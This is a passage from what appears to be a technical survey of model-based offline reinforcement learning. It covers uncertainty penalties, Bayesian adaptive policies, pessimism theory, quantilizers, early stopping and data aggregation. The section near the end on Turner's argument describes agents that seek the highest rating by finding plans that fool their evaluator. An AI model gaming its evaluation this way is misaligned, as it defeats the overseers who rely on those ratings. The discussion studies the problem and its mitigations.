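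With learned models, RAVL averages 77 over the 12 D4RL datasets, slightly below MOBILE. It performs just as well with the true dynamics, averaging 96 over the nine datasets in the table, compared with 94 with the learned model. Sims and colleagues retuned RAVL's diversity setting for the true dynamics, but the penalty methods had no equivalent setting to retune, because their penalty is then zero whatever its coefficient.

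Longer rollouts are another remedy for overestimation. After H steps, the value of the last state is multiplied by gᴴ, where g is the discount factor. When g is 0.99, this leaves 95% of the value after 5 steps but 13% after 200. Ni and colleagues found that long rollouts reduced overestimation when the penalty was removed, although they also gave the model's errors more time to accumulate.

### How far this undercuts the usual account

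The edge-of-reach result does not contradict MOPO's theorem, which assumes that training finds the best policy in the penalised model. Training on short rollouts may not find that policy if the value estimates for the final states are untrained. With the true dynamics, the penalised return equals the true return, so the bound is exact, but the algorithm can still produce a policy that scores 7 out of 100.

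The result changes the explanation of MOPO's success on D4RL. Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties helped there mainly by accident. The model tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalising uncertainty discourages visits to those states. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These correlations are modest, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that MOPO gained little from knowing the model's true error, because a penalty that mainly keeps the policy away from edge-of-reach states need not measure that error closely.

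Sims and colleagues extend their conclusion to all existing methods of this family, but they did not test them all. COMBO's penalty is based on comparing the policy's behaviour with the data, so it would not vanish with perfect dynamics. RAMBO, which uses an adversary to change the model, was not in the experiment. MOReL's penalty would vanish, but its original version trained the policy with a different algorithm, natural policy gradient, so the collapse in the table does not directly test it.

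D4RL is also a favourable case for their account because models learned from its data are accurate over a few steps, which leaves little model error for a policy to exploit. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems may occur together elsewhere. On a benchmark that uses camera images, they kept a penalty on the dynamics alongside RAVL because it improved the results. Edge-of-reach effects cannot explain the bad plans that Tian and colleagues found, since their planners scored predicted states by distance to the goal and used no learned value function.

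Good D4RL scores are therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty penalty prevents model exploitation, or that a penalty method will keep working as its model improves. When Sims and colleagues gradually moved the model towards the true dynamics on one Walker2d dataset, MOPO eventually failed, even though they tried coefficients from 1 to 200.

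## Planning for many possible models instead of the worst one

A robust policy avoids the fast push even if only one improbable model predicts that it will fail. A designer can instead weight each model that fits the data by its probability and choose the policy with the best average return. This Bayesian approach treats an action missing from the records as uncertain. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with treating the action as bad or as reliably good. The approach is much more useful if the policy can remember what has happened and change course when a prediction fails.

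### Averaging over the models that fit

The designer starts from a prior, which gives each possible model a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by the probability the model assigns to the recorded data. After rescaling so that they add up to one, the results form the posterior. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, define the best policy as the solution of

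maximise over policies π the average over models m of J(π, m)

where J is the expected return and the average weights each model by its posterior probability. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so no policy scores worse by this objective than by the robust one.

If a planner uses only one best-fit model, any error in that model affects its scores in full. If it averages over many models, an error counts only in proportion to the probability of the models that share it. The patchy model from an earlier section overrated one option in 1,000 by 10 points. When the planner used it to search 2,500 options, the chosen option had a true value of only 0.9 on average, while the best was worth 3.5. If 100 such models make their errors independently and the planner averages their scores, an option that three of them overrate gains only 0.3 points, and in 99% of searches no option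 gains more than that. The planner then does almost as well as it would with a perfect model. Averaging doesn't help if all 100 models overrate the same options.

A correct posterior also removes the optimizer's curse. It takes account of all the information in the data, so a policy's average return under it is the right forecast, even if the designer chose the policy for its high average. Smith and Winkler's correction for single estimates works the same way. Both depend on a prior that reflects how often good and bad cases occur.

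### Why the policy needs a memory

Suppose the robot arm makes ten pushes in an episode. A slow push is worth 5 points, and a fast push is worth 7 in one model and 3 in another, with equal probability. A policy that always pushes slowly or always pushes fast averages 50 points. A policy that tries one fast push and then keeps to the better kind scores 70 if fast pushes are good and 3 + 9 × 5 = 48 if they are bad, an average of 59. Trying a fast push is better on average than always pushing slowly as long as the probability that fast pushes are good is above 1/11.

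This calculation assumes that the arm can recover from a bad push. If a bad fast push instead knocks the block off the table and ends the episode with 3 points, trying a fast push averages only 36.5 points. The Bayesian policy then keeps to slow pushes unless the good case has a probability above 70%. This caution requires no penalty, because one of the policy's models includes the accident.

PETS, the planner with an ensemble of five networks, also averaged over models. However, it scored fixed sequences of actions, so a push by the arm scored no higher for the information it would provide. A Bayesian policy can plan different next actions for different results of the push.

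Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a problem with hidden information, which they call an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). At the start of each imagined episode, one model is sampled from the posterior, and the policy has to do well without observing which one. The epistemic POMDP is closely related to the Bayes-adaptive decision processes that Duff studied in *Optimal Learning* (2002).

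Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only the current state and how far each model's probability has changed during the episode. After every step, the policy multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to the observed outcome, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose two models start at 50% each, and the arm makes a fast push that sends the block a long way. If one model gave this outcome a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.1, their probabilities become 89% and 11%.

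They also prove that in some tasks the best policy without memory does far worse than the best adaptive one. In their example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked, and a picture indicates which door is open. Suppose the agent reads new pictures correctly 70% of the time. A policy that always goes to the likeliest door gets stuck in the other 30% of episodes, because failing to open a door doesn't change the state and so doesn't change the action. Pessimism doesn't help, but an agent that remembers which doors it has tried gets out within four attempts. (A policy that picks doors at random also gets out eventually, which is one reason randomness can help a policy without memory.)

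### A slot machine with an untried arm

Ni and colleagues tested adaptation on the two slot-machine arms from the previous section. An episode lasts 100 pulls, and each payout is worth 1 point. All 1,000 pulls in the dataset are of the familiar arm, which pays half the time. The networks' estimates of the other arm's payout rate range from well below 0.5 to well above it. A heavily penalised policy stays with the familiar arm, but the Bayesian policy tries the other one early in the episode, then settles on whichever seems better.

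One simple rule is to pull the untried arm ten times, keep pulling it if it pays out at least six times, and otherwise return to the familiar arm. The table shows the expected points for this rule at the five payout rates that Ni and colleagues tested.

| Payout rate of the untried arm | Always the familiar arm | Ten trial pulls, then a choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47.1 |
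| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 67.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 |

The rule's expected loss is at most 5 points, while its gain can reach 49. The trained Bayesian agent showed the same pattern. It did slightly worse than the penalised agents when the untried arm was worse, and clearly better than the heavily penalised ones when that arm was better.

Whether trying the untried arm improves the average score depends on the prior. If every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the rule averages 60.2 points. If 95% of untried arms have a payout rate of 0.3 and only 5% have a rate of 0.7, it averages 48.2, which is worse than never trying. The second prior is plausible when an expert collected the data and had reasons for avoiding the other arm. In the experiment, the networks' estimates differed mostly because of their random starting weights, so the spread doesn't show how often untried arms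 are good.

The slot machine also suits adaptation because no pull does lasting damage, each pull gives immediate feedback, and there is only one unfamiliar option to test. A robot arm with thousands of possible pushes can't try each one ten times.

### How NEUBAY works

Ghosh and colleagues considered a posterior over dynamics too hard to learn accurately, so their own algorithm uses an ensemble of value functions instead. Ni and colleagues class that algorithm as conservative, because it trains each value function on the lowest estimate in a group. Several other methods inspired by the Bayesian view kept an uncertainty penalty. Ni and colleagues wanted to do without one. Their algorithm, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), uses an ensemble of dynamics models as the posterior and gives each network equal probability:

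1. Train 128 networks on the fixed dataset and keep the 100 that best predict held-out records. These networks don't change afterwards.
2. Pick a random moment from a recorded episode, along with everything that happened before it.
3. Pick one network and run the current policy in it from that moment.
4. End the rollout if the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value it reaches anywhere in the recorded data, or if the episode would have ended anyway.
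5. Train the policy and its value function on the recorded and imagined parts of these episodes, then return to the second step.

The policy and value function are recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the episode from one step to the next. This summary replaces explicit probabilities for the 100 models. On the real robot, the policy's weights stay fixed, but its summary changes with each observation.

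MBPO picks a new network at every step, but NEUBAY keeps the same one for the whole rollout so that the policy can learn to identify which network it is in. In principle, the policy could also learn to recognise a particular network and exploit its errors. If the real environment resembles that network for a while, the policy may try the same exploit on the real robot. A failed attempt would then count as evidence against that network, which limits the damage if the failure is recoverable.

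MOReL gives a large negative reward when a rollout enters unknown territory. When NEUBAY ends a rollout, it applies no penalty and uses the value function's estimate of the remaining return. That estimate may be far too high, because training may never correct the value of the rollout's last state (the edge-of-reach problem).

### Why longer rollouts reduced overestimation

NEUBAY reduces the effect of these bad estimates by making rollouts long. Let e(j) be the error in the estimated value j steps before the end of a rollout, and let e(0) = E be the error at the last state. The Bellman update discounts the next state's error by g and adds a training error of at most d, so

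e(j) ≤ d + g × e(j − 1).

Applying this H times gives

e(H) ≤ d × (1 − gᴴ)/(1 − g) + gᴴ × E.

Suppose g is 0.99, d is 0.1, and the value of the last state is 1,000 points too high. The bound at the start of the rollout is then 951 points for a 5-step rollout, 143 for 200 steps and 17 for 500. Longer rollouts replace the value function's estimate with rewards the model predicts.

The bound compares the estimate with the policy's true value inside the model, so it does not include the model's errors. NEUBAY limits those errors by using layer normalisation and ending rollouts where the networks' predictions disagree.

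Ni and colleagues also tested fixed rollout lengths, with no penalty in any run. The average scores across the 12 D4RL datasets of simulated running robots are as follows.

| Rollout length | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 14.8 |
| 10 steps | 24.8 |
| 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Ended by disagreement | 80.1 |

A stricter limit on disagreement had a similar effect to a short fixed rollout length. With the standard limit, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps on most tasks. When the limit was lowered to a level that 10% of the recorded data exceeded, rollouts lasted about 1 to 10 steps and the average score fell to 22.5. Where performance collapsed, the estimated values were far above the returns the policy earned.

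Janner and colleagues found that rollouts of up to 15 steps worked best on Hopper, which seems to contradict these results. But their method, MBPO, keeps collecting real data, which probably corrects many inflated values, and its longer rollouts used a fixed length and no layer normalisation. In offline learning, short rollouts depended on the penalty to avoid states with inflated values. NEUBAY's results therefore support Sims and colleagues' explanation for the penalty's success.

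### Results against conservative methods

The table compares NEUBAY with the best conservative method that uses a model. NeoRL's robots are similar to D4RL's, but its data is less varied. Adroit involves handling objects, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
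| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY trails the best method overall on every benchmark, though it comes close on D4RL. Only three of its seven record scores are statistically significant improvements. Results also varied widely between training runs. On the medium Walker2d data, NEUBAY averaged 106.4, ahead of the previous best of 95.5, but the standard deviation across six runs was 23.

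AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, and the method scored almost nothing in the largest maze. In the failed runs that Ni and colleagues examined, the robot often stayed near its start or ran into nearby walls. They blame limited exploration and the difficulty of modelling contact over long periods. LEQ, the best method on this benchmark, deliberately trains its value function towards low estimates, so a conservative policy can still solve these mazes.

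Ni and colleagues tuned their settings using scores from the real simulator, as is done in most work on these benchmarks. For each D4RL dataset, they tried five learning rates for the recurrent part of the networks and three ways of weighting real against imagined data, then reported the best combination. The conservative methods were tuned with similar access to the simulator, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But it doesn't show how well any of these methods would do if the designer had only the dataset, and picking the best of up to 15 noisy scores can inflate the result. Ni and colleagues suggest testing policies in the learned posterior instead, although a policy that exploits an error shared by all the networks would pass that test.

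### Adding a penalty back

Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY and varied its coefficient λ to measure the penalty's effect. They divided the ensemble's disagreement by its average on the recorded data, so that the same λ has a comparable effect on each dataset. The Adroit and AntMaze figures leave out the datasets on which NEUBAY scored nearly zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
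|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, a strong penalty did harm and a weak one made little difference on D4RL. In AntMaze even the weakest penalty was ruinous.

The averages hide some large gains on individual datasets. A coefficient of 0.2 raised the score on the medium Hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8. On the random Hopper data, 0.04 raised it from 24.5 to 48.2, and on human demonstrations of handling a pen, 1.0 raised it from 20.8 to 35.9. Choosing the best of the five coefficients for each D4RL dataset would give an average of 86.8, higher than that of any method in the comparison. But picking the best of several noisy results inflates this figure, and doing so requires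 access to the real simulator. The sweep also kept learning rates and data weights that Ni and colleagues had chosen for λ = 0, which puts the penalised versions at a disadvantage. The sweep therefore shows that no single coefficient suits every dataset, but is weaker evidence that zero is the best default.

### What the memory and the ensemble contributed

Ni and colleagues also replaced the recurrent policy with one that uses only the current state. The D4RL average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8, which suggests that adaptation is not the main source of NEUBAY's success. Memory mattered much more on a few tasks. Without it, the score on one Hopper dataset dropped from 110.6 to 47.2, and the AntMaze average from 43.2 to 1.3.

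Ni and colleagues suggest that the running tasks leave little uncertainty about which model is correct, so a single observation may be enough to identify it. In a maze, by contrast, the robot has to gather information about the layout over many steps. Most of the D4RL result therefore seems to come from averaging over models and from long rollouts, and the slot-machine example does little to explain why NEUBAY works on running robots.

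Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 20 also lowered the D4RL average to 71.6, and reducing it to five lowered the average to 65.9. This would be expected if averaging dilutes individual errors, although a larger ensemble may also give a better measure of the disagreement used to decide when to end rollouts.

NEUBAY is still cautious in several ways, although it has no "explicit conservatism", which Ni and colleagues define as deliberately adding pessimism to the learning of the policy. It ends a rollout where the networks disagree, which limits its reliance on the model outside the data. Each value update also uses the lower of two estimates drawn at random from ten. When Ni and colleagues replaced this procedure with a more standard one, the D4RL average fell to 70.3. On 11 of the 12 D4RL datasets, the best setting gave real data at least half the weight in training, compared with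 the 5% that conservative methods commonly use. Ni and colleagues describe a large weight on real data as a softer way of limiting trust in the model.

### When pessimism is the better rule

The theory of offline learning mostly concerns policies that cannot adapt once deployed. For these, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) divides a learned policy's loss into three parts: uncertainty inherent in the data, imperfect optimisation, and what it calls spurious correlation. Spurious correlation occurs when actions unrelated to the best policy happen to have good results in the data and mislead the learner.

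This third part resembles the optimizer's curse. Suppose one slot-machine arm has paid half the time over 1,000 recorded pulls. Another 100 arms have four pulls each and really pay 30% of the time. At least one of them will almost certainly have paid three or four times out of four, so a rule that picks the highest average picks a bad arm. A pessimistic rule might subtract 1.2/√n from an average over n pulls, which is roughly a 95% confidence margin. The familiar arm then scores 0.46, while an arm with a perfect record over four pulls scores only 0.40.

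The paper proves that a valid penalty removes the loss from spurious correlation. The remaining loss depends only on how well the data cover the path of the best policy, even if coverage is poor elsewhere. In problems where rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee.

However, a worst-case guarantee does not by itself favour pessimism. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies rules that score each slot-machine arm by its average plus or minus a multiple of its confidence margin. Adding the margin is optimistic, subtracting it is pessimistic, and ignoring it is neutral. The paper proves that all these rules are minimax optimal, meaning that none has a better worst case than the others in the sense the theory uses. The two pushes illustrate this, because a pessimist who always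 makes the slow push loses 2 points if the fast push is worth 7, and an optimist who always makes the fast push loses 2 points if it is worth 3.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be the best possible on every individual problem. To compare the rules, they weight each problem by how hard it is to predict the value of the best option. This criterion can justify pessimism. A pessimistic rule does badly when there is little data on the best option, which would make the problem hard for any method, whereas an optimistic rule can do badly even when the best option's value is well known, and so incur a loss that was avoidable.

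Ni and colleagues, by contrast, construct a two-armed problem and prove that the Bayesian policy beats the robust one by a margin that depends on how well the data cover each policy's behaviour. The Bayesian policy has the advantage when data are scarce or come from behaviour unlike the best policy's. But their proof that the robust policy must lose applies to any fixed policy computed from the data, so it doesn't show that pessimism in particular causes the loss. It is a stronger argument for adapting during the episode than for averaging over models.

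The experimental results partly match the theory. Ni and colleagues grouped the 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by coverage (how varied the recorded states and actions are). They then counted how often NEUBAY had the highest score or one statistically indistinguishable from the highest.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
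| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Pessimism suits narrow data from a fairly competent controller. Such data cover much of what a good policy would do, and 100 networks trained on the same few movements are likely to share mistakes that averaging cannot remove. Ni and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian approach is weak on narrow data because the posterior is hard to model. It can gain more from poor but varied data, since copying the poor behaviour would not produce a good policy and the variety makes differences between the networks' predictions informative. When the data contain plenty of expert behaviour as well as weaker behaviour, the choice matters less. On the three D4RL datasets of this kind, NEUBAY scored between 109 and 121 without a penalty and between 96 and 110 with the strongest penalty.

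The harm a failed trial can do matters as much as the data. Adaptation works when the robot can detect a mistake, recover from it and use what it has learned in the rest of the episode. The policy may not get a second attempt if one bad action can cause serious damage. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

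## Keeping the planner near the data, or bringing data to the planner

Most of the exploitation described so far depends on a gap between the training data and the plans the planner chooses. A designer can close this gap by keeping the planner near the recorded behaviour or by collecting data on the plans it chooses. Staying near the recorded behaviour avoids failed trials but gives up good plans that nobody has tried. Collecting new data can identify those plans, but only if the controller carries out some bad ones too.

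### Penalising unfamiliar trajectories

An uncertainty penalty depends on how unsure the model is. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, instead penalised plans for being unusual. A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to restore data after someone has added random noise. They trained one on short stretches of recorded states and actions, and subtracted from each plan's score

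α × ‖g(x) − x‖²

where x is a stretch of the plan, g(x) is the network's restored version of it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An ideal network shifts x towards more common data. Suppose recorded push speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The ideal network then shrinks every deviation from the average by a fifth. A push 1 standard deviation from the average has a penalty of 0.04α, and one 3 standard deviations away has a penalty of 0.36α.

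The first test used a simulated chemical reactor with three valves and half a million steps of data from hand-designed controllers. The task was to raise production by 30% without breaking a pressure limit. Without the penalty, the planner moved the valves abruptly, and its plan broke the limit in the simulator. With the penalty, the planner improved on the controllers that had produced the data, reaching the target much faster, in about ten hours.

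On half-cheetah, Boney and colleagues added the penalty to planners using fully trained PETS models. This raised the cross-entropy planner's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, although results varied by about 3,000 between runs. A gradient-based planner failed completely without the penalty and averaged 12,796 with it.

When the penalised planner also collected the training data, it learned to run within a couple of episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and never matched PETS. Boney and colleagues blame the loss of exploration, since the penalty discourages any gait unlike those already recorded. They also used a single network instead of an ensemble, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

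They argue that a planner will not exploit the denoising network, because the network learns which direction leads to more common data. But their penalty depends only on the size of the network's correction, which can be zero far from any data. For example, if half of the arm's recorded pushes are on the left of the block and half are on the right, an ideal network makes no correction to a push exactly halfway between them.

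*Diffuser* (2022), by Janner, Du and colleagues, merges the model and the planner. It trains a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, on whole recorded trajectories. Planning starts from random noise, and a learned estimate of the return steers each step towards better trajectories. The resulting plan tends to resemble recorded behaviour. Diffuser can join parts of different recordings into a new route, but is unlikely to produce a movement unlike any in the recordings. If the steering is too strong, the plan can exploit errors in the return estimate.

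### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Resemblance to the data is a poor test when the search has already made the predicted states look normal. Tian and colleagues therefore use what they call a *round-trip check*, which tests whether a plan's actions agree with its predicted states. They train a small network to infer the action taken between two successive recorded states. During planning, this network infers actions from the world model's predicted states, and the planner penalises any mismatch with the planned actions.

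Suppose a plan moves the gripper 8 centimetres against the block, and the model wrongly predicts that the block will move only 4. In the records, when a block moved 4 centimetres, the gripper had also moved 4. The small network therefore infers that the gripper moved 4 centimetres, and the plan incurs a penalty for the difference between 4 and 8.

The world models in these experiments predict one state for every five actions, and different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. For example, moving 1 centimetre and then 3 can end in the same place as moving 2 and then 2, so only the total can be inferred from the states. A network that had to predict the separate movements would tend to output 2 and 2, and the check would then penalise the equally good plan of 1 and 3. Tian and colleagues therefore compare totals. On Wall, comparing totals raised success from 0.39 to 0.76, while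 comparing separate actions raised it to 0.64.

The table gives success rates without replanning, starting with the planners that most often lost a solution they had already found.

| Task | World model | Planner | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.41 |
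| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.88 |
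| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped all seven planners that often lost solutions, but it reduced success for five of the six that rarely did. The small network can err on an unfamiliar but accurate prediction, which makes the planner reject a good plan. Tian and colleagues recommend using the check only where it is needed, which they determine by running plans on about 50 separate problems. They also used such problems to set the penalty's strength. A designer working offline cannot run plans to make either choice.

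On Wall, the check brought the planner's success rate close to the 0.82 achieved by fine-tuning the model on corrected position labels, and above the 0.61 achieved by penalising ensemble disagreement. Replanning removed most of the check's advantage on Wall, where success was 0.88 without it and 0.89 with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 with replanning.

When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search iterations on Wall to 60, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The planner may have started to exploit errors in the small network too, although they did not test this.

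### Choosing at random among the better plans

A planner can also avoid the worst overestimates by not always taking the top-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of plans that the designer considers reasonably safe, such as the old controller's behaviour. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

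expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

If the old controller's plans cause 2 euros of damage on average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of those plans causes at most 200 euros of damage on average. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans the model overrates.

The patchy model, which overrates one option in 1,000 by 10 points, shows how the choice of q matters.

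| Fraction q | Chance of picking an overrated option | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | Almost 100% | 0.0 |

With the same model, taking the best of 1,000 options gave an expected true value of 1.4. Picking from the top 1% (q = 1%) does better, but setting q to 0.1% would yield almost only overrated options. Taking the best of n random samples satisfies the same bound, with n in place of 1/q, but the cross-entropy method does not.

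The bound limits good plans as much as bad ones. If the old controller would try an excellent push once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 1% picks it at most once in 10,000. The bound also weakens when the quantilizer makes many choices. With q at 10%, five choices in a row can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely as it was under the old controller. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the designer then needs a base distribution over them.

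### Stopping the optimisation early

Another option is to stop an ordinary optimiser before it does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a stopping rule for optimising a proxy reward in an environment with known dynamics.

Their geometric argument represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. The return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function has one direction in which its return rises fastest.

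Suppose the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction differ by at most an angle θ, which is less than 90°. At first, the optimiser can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return. When it reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn and move along that face. If its new direction is at an angle φ to the proxy's, it may be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward's. The true return can fall once that sum exceeds 90°.

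The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so a designer can detect this point without knowing the true reward. The rule is to stop when

gain per unit of distance < sin θ × largest possible gain per unit of distance.

The optimiser stops when the proxy's gain falls below 50% of its largest possible value if θ is 30°, or below 87% if θ is 60°. Under steepest ascent, the gain does not recover later, because it keeps shrinking as the optimiser turns.

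Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of proxy reward and small artificial environment. Without it, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They note that continuing past the stopping point would raise the return under most of the possible true rewards and lower it under almost none. Using the rule therefore means losing likely gains to protect against the worst case.

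The rule does not carry over directly to a learned dynamics model, because wrong dynamics change the shape itself, so the optimiser may move towards frequencies that no real policy can produce. A simpler approach is to choose the stopping point by trial. Tian and colleagues did this on separate problems and recovered the planner's peak success rate on Wall and Cube, but gained nothing on TwoRoom.

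### The case against searching for the highest rating

These methods limit the search for highly rated plans, but they still rely on it. Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in several posts in 2022, including *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans*, that designers should not build agents around such a search. His argument runs as follows:

1. Any evaluator that people can build will rate some bad plans very highly.
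2. The number of possible plans is so large that a thorough search will probably include some of them.
3. An agent that wants the highest rating has a reason to find these plans, and a more capable agent will find them more easily.
4. Improving the evaluator therefore leads to a contest between the designers and their own agent.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One wants whatever his mother would rate highly, so he would welcome a way to fool her. The other wants to work hard and has no reason to fool her. Turner thinks designers should aim for an agent like the second child, which would still evaluate plans but would not have a high evaluation as its goal.

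Critics replied that such an agent still has to compare plans using imperfect estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too. The hard-working child can still pick a study plan he overrates. Turner answers that an agent need not search every possible plan. It can consider the few that its experience suggests, and it has a reason to avoid searches it expects to mislead it. Another difficulty is that engineers know how to write down a score and search for its maximum, but have no comparably reliable way to give an agent particular values.

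An ordinary planner can exploit errors in its model without any intent to do so, because the cross-entropy method moves towards high scores whatever their cause. Turner's advice to search less therefore applies to control even without an account of the agent's values. Dream-MPC, for example, makes only small adjustments to a trained policy's plans, so it cannot find a plan very different from anything the policy would propose.

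### What a failed plan adds to the data

When a controller carries out an overrated plan, it collects data where the model was wrong. In the earlier example of push speeds, a parabola fitted to speeds from 0 to 1 led the planner to choose a speed of 3.5, which had a true score of −0.9. Suppose the designer adds this result to the data, gives it as much weight as all the old records combined, and fits a new parabola. The planner then chooses a speed of 1.5, which has a true score of 1.16. That is better than anything in the records and close to the best possible score of 1.22.

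The correction works less well if the model cannot represent the true curve. With a straight-line model and a speed limit of 4, the planner first chooses a speed of 4, which scores −2.4. After retraining, the line slopes downwards, so the planner chooses not to push at all. The new model predicts a score of 0.83 for this, but the true score is 0.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this process without assuming that any available model is exactly right. They begin with a designer who collects data once. Suppose costs per step lie between 0 and 1, and let e be the model's average total variation error on the training data. If the planner finds the best policy in the model, then compared with any other policy π, its true cost is higher by at most

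(c + c′) × g × h² × e

where g is the discount factor and h the effective horizon. The coefficient c is the largest factor by which the chosen policy visits any combination of state and action more often than the data do, and c′ is the same factor for π.

A large c′ is unavoidable, because a designer cannot expect to match a policy whose behaviour is missing from the data, whereas a large c results from the policy the planner chooses. If the records contain a situation once in 10,000 steps, and the new policy spends half its time there, c is at least 5,000. Ross and Bagnell point out that a model may greatly underestimate the cost of rarely recorded situations, which leads the planner to choose a policy that visits them.

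Their remedy, data aggregation, repeats four steps:

1. Find a good policy in the current model.
2. Run it on the real system and record what happens.
3. Collect an equal amount of data from a fixed source, such as an expert's demonstrations.
4. Add both sets to all the earlier data and fit a new model.

Half of each round's new data comes from the current policy, so no situation is more than twice as common under that policy as in the new data. On these data, c is at most 2, however unusual the policy is, and c′ is at most twice its value on the fixed source alone. The relevant error is now the current model's error on data it has not yet been trained on. Ross and Bagnell fit the model with a "no-regret" method, whose average error over many rounds is guaranteed to approach that of the best single model for all the data. If some available model fits all these data well and the fixed source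 covers good behaviour, the procedure eventually finds a policy nearly as good as the best one the source covers.

Engineers had long used similar loops. The theorem explains why the data must include the controller's own behaviour, but failures while collecting that data can still be dangerous or expensive.

### How many failures it can take

The number of failed trials depends on how far the model generalises from each one. The patchy model overrates about ten of 10,000 options. If each trial corrects only the model's estimate for the option tried, the planner has to try all ten before it chooses a good option. With a million options, that would take about 1,000 failures. But if all the errors have a single cause, such as a wrong estimate of friction, one failure may be enough to correct them all.

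Replanning can correct a push that starts to drift off course, but it can't help if the push breaks the gripper immediately. On an expensive machine, even a few trials may cost too much, which makes simulators and recorded data attractive.

### Training on the planner's mistakes

Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested two ways of improving DINO-WM, one of the world models in Tian and colleagues' experiments. One of them, the online method, is a form of data aggregation. A gradient-based planner finds actions to connect the start and end of an expert's trajectory. The method then runs those actions in a simulator and trains the model on the true results.

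The adversarial method needs no simulator. It slightly changes recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original next state. The table gives success rates in per cent for a single plan, without replanning.

| Task | Planner | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Gradient-based | 54 | 52 | 82 |
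| PushT | Cross-entropy | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| PointMaze | Gradient-based | 24 | 14 | 70 |
| PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 90 | 62 | 88 |
| Wall | Gradient-based | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Wall | Cross-entropy | 32 | 54 | 30 |

(The creators of DINO-WM reported 74% for the original model on Wall with the cross-entropy planner. Parthasarathy and colleagues could reproduce only the 32% shown here.)

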